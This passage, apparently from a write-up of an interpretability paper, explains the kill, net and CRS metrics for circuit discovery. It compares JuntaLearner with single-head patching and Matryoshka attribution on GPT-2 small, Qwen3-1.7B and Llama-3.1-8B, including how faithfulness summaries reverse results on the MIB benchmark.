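However, pinning can block the route by which a component normally acts. For example, S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers' attention. If the name movers are pinned at their clean values, corrupting an S-inhibition head can affect the output only by other routes.

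This may be why pinning every eligible head lowered all three of the paper's evaluation scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but reduced their necessity and faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated these changes with a statistical model of their training runs. Only the two drops on Qwen3 were larger than one standard deviation of the estimate, so the other changes could easily be noise. The default settings for all three models don't use pinning.

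### Kill and net

A circuit can support a behaviour on its own without being necessary, and it can be necessary without being specific to the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add two measures to faithfulness. Kill measures necessity:

Kill = (Y intact − Y with the circuit patched) / (Y intact − Y with all candidates patched)

The 26-head IOI circuit from the earlier experiments has a kill of 4.75/3.68 = 1.29, which is above 1 because patching the circuit does more damage than patching every head. Its faithfulness on the same scale is (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61.

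Net measures specificity by subtracting the average damage to other tasks:

Net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill)

If patching a circuit gives a kill of 0.8 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others, its net is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The 0.1 is the mean kill on the other four tasks, with −0.2 counted as zero so that an improvement on one task doesn't offset damage to another. This measure is needed because patching the first MLP alone in GPT-2 small removes the behaviour on every task tested.

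Each measure changes with circuit size. The circuit recognition score (CRS) averages each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and caps values at 1. The logarithmic scale gives circuits of one to five heads about as much weight as circuits of five to 25 heads.

### A narrow lead over single-head patching

The experiments covered five tasks on each of three models, with attention heads as the candidates. The table gives average CRS values. "Signed" rankings order heads by how much patching them lowers the logit difference, starting with the largest drop, while the unsigned ranking uses the absolute size of the effect.

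| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact single-head patching, unsigned | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

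With one setting per model, JuntaLearner beats signed single-head patching by 0.01 on kill and net and ties on faithfulness. Keeping the sign of the single-head scores makes a larger difference, of 0.07 to 0.09. The tuned version's lead comes partly from selection, because it takes the best of 24 to 76 configurations separately for each combination of model, task and measure.

The methods differ more in their worst cases than in their averages. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner's lowest net score was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for signed single-head patching and −0.03 for Matryoshka attribution. A negative net score means that removing the circuit damaged other tasks more than its own task.

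Some evidence suggests that training on sets helps. Starting with large sets and shrinking them did better than training on single heads throughout, on every measure and model. But each estimated gain was less than one standard deviation, so the evidence is mainly that the gains were all in the same direction.

JuntaLearner's speed is a clearer advantage on large models. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, while exact single-head patching took 97 minutes. The running time of exact patching grows with the number of heads, while JuntaLearner's depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, which have fewer heads, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching. These times exclude the search for good settings, which covered 158 configurations on Llama.

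### How the metric reverses the verdict on MIB

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran JuntaLearner once on each of MIB's 12 combinations and compared the results with the circuits released for Matryoshka attribution. The faithfulness result depends on how the benchmark summarises the curve.

| Summary of faithfulness | Treatment of values above 1 | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | Extra credit | Matryoshka attribution |
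| Circuit-model distance (CMD) | Penalty | JuntaLearner |
| CRS | No credit or penalty | Matryoshka attribution |

CMD is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 at every size has a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of about 0. A circuit with a faithfulness of 5 at every size has a CPR of about 5 and a CMD of about 4, so it scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. Across the 12 combinations, the sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution.

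Most of Matryoshka attribution's lead on CPR came from values above 1, but its average faithfulness also rose faster at small circuit sizes, which is why it won on CRS. JuntaLearner won on kill and net under all three summaries.

These results largely follow from what each method trains for. Matryoshka attribution keeps a set and patches the rest, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the set itself, as kill does. In an OR circuit, either component alone preserves the behaviour, so both must be patched to remove it. An AND circuit needs both components, so patching either one removes the behaviour. A good ranking for preserving the behaviour can therefore be a poor one for removing it, and vice versa, even if both methods work perfectly.

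The benchmark comparison used one training run per combination, and some of the kill and net scores were computed from as few as 17 test pairs. The comparison also doesn't test whether Matryoshka attribution has to overshoot. The method accepts other losses, so a researcher could train it to match the intact model's output distribution instead of maximising the logit difference. That would show how much of the gap in CMD comes from the loss rather than the method.
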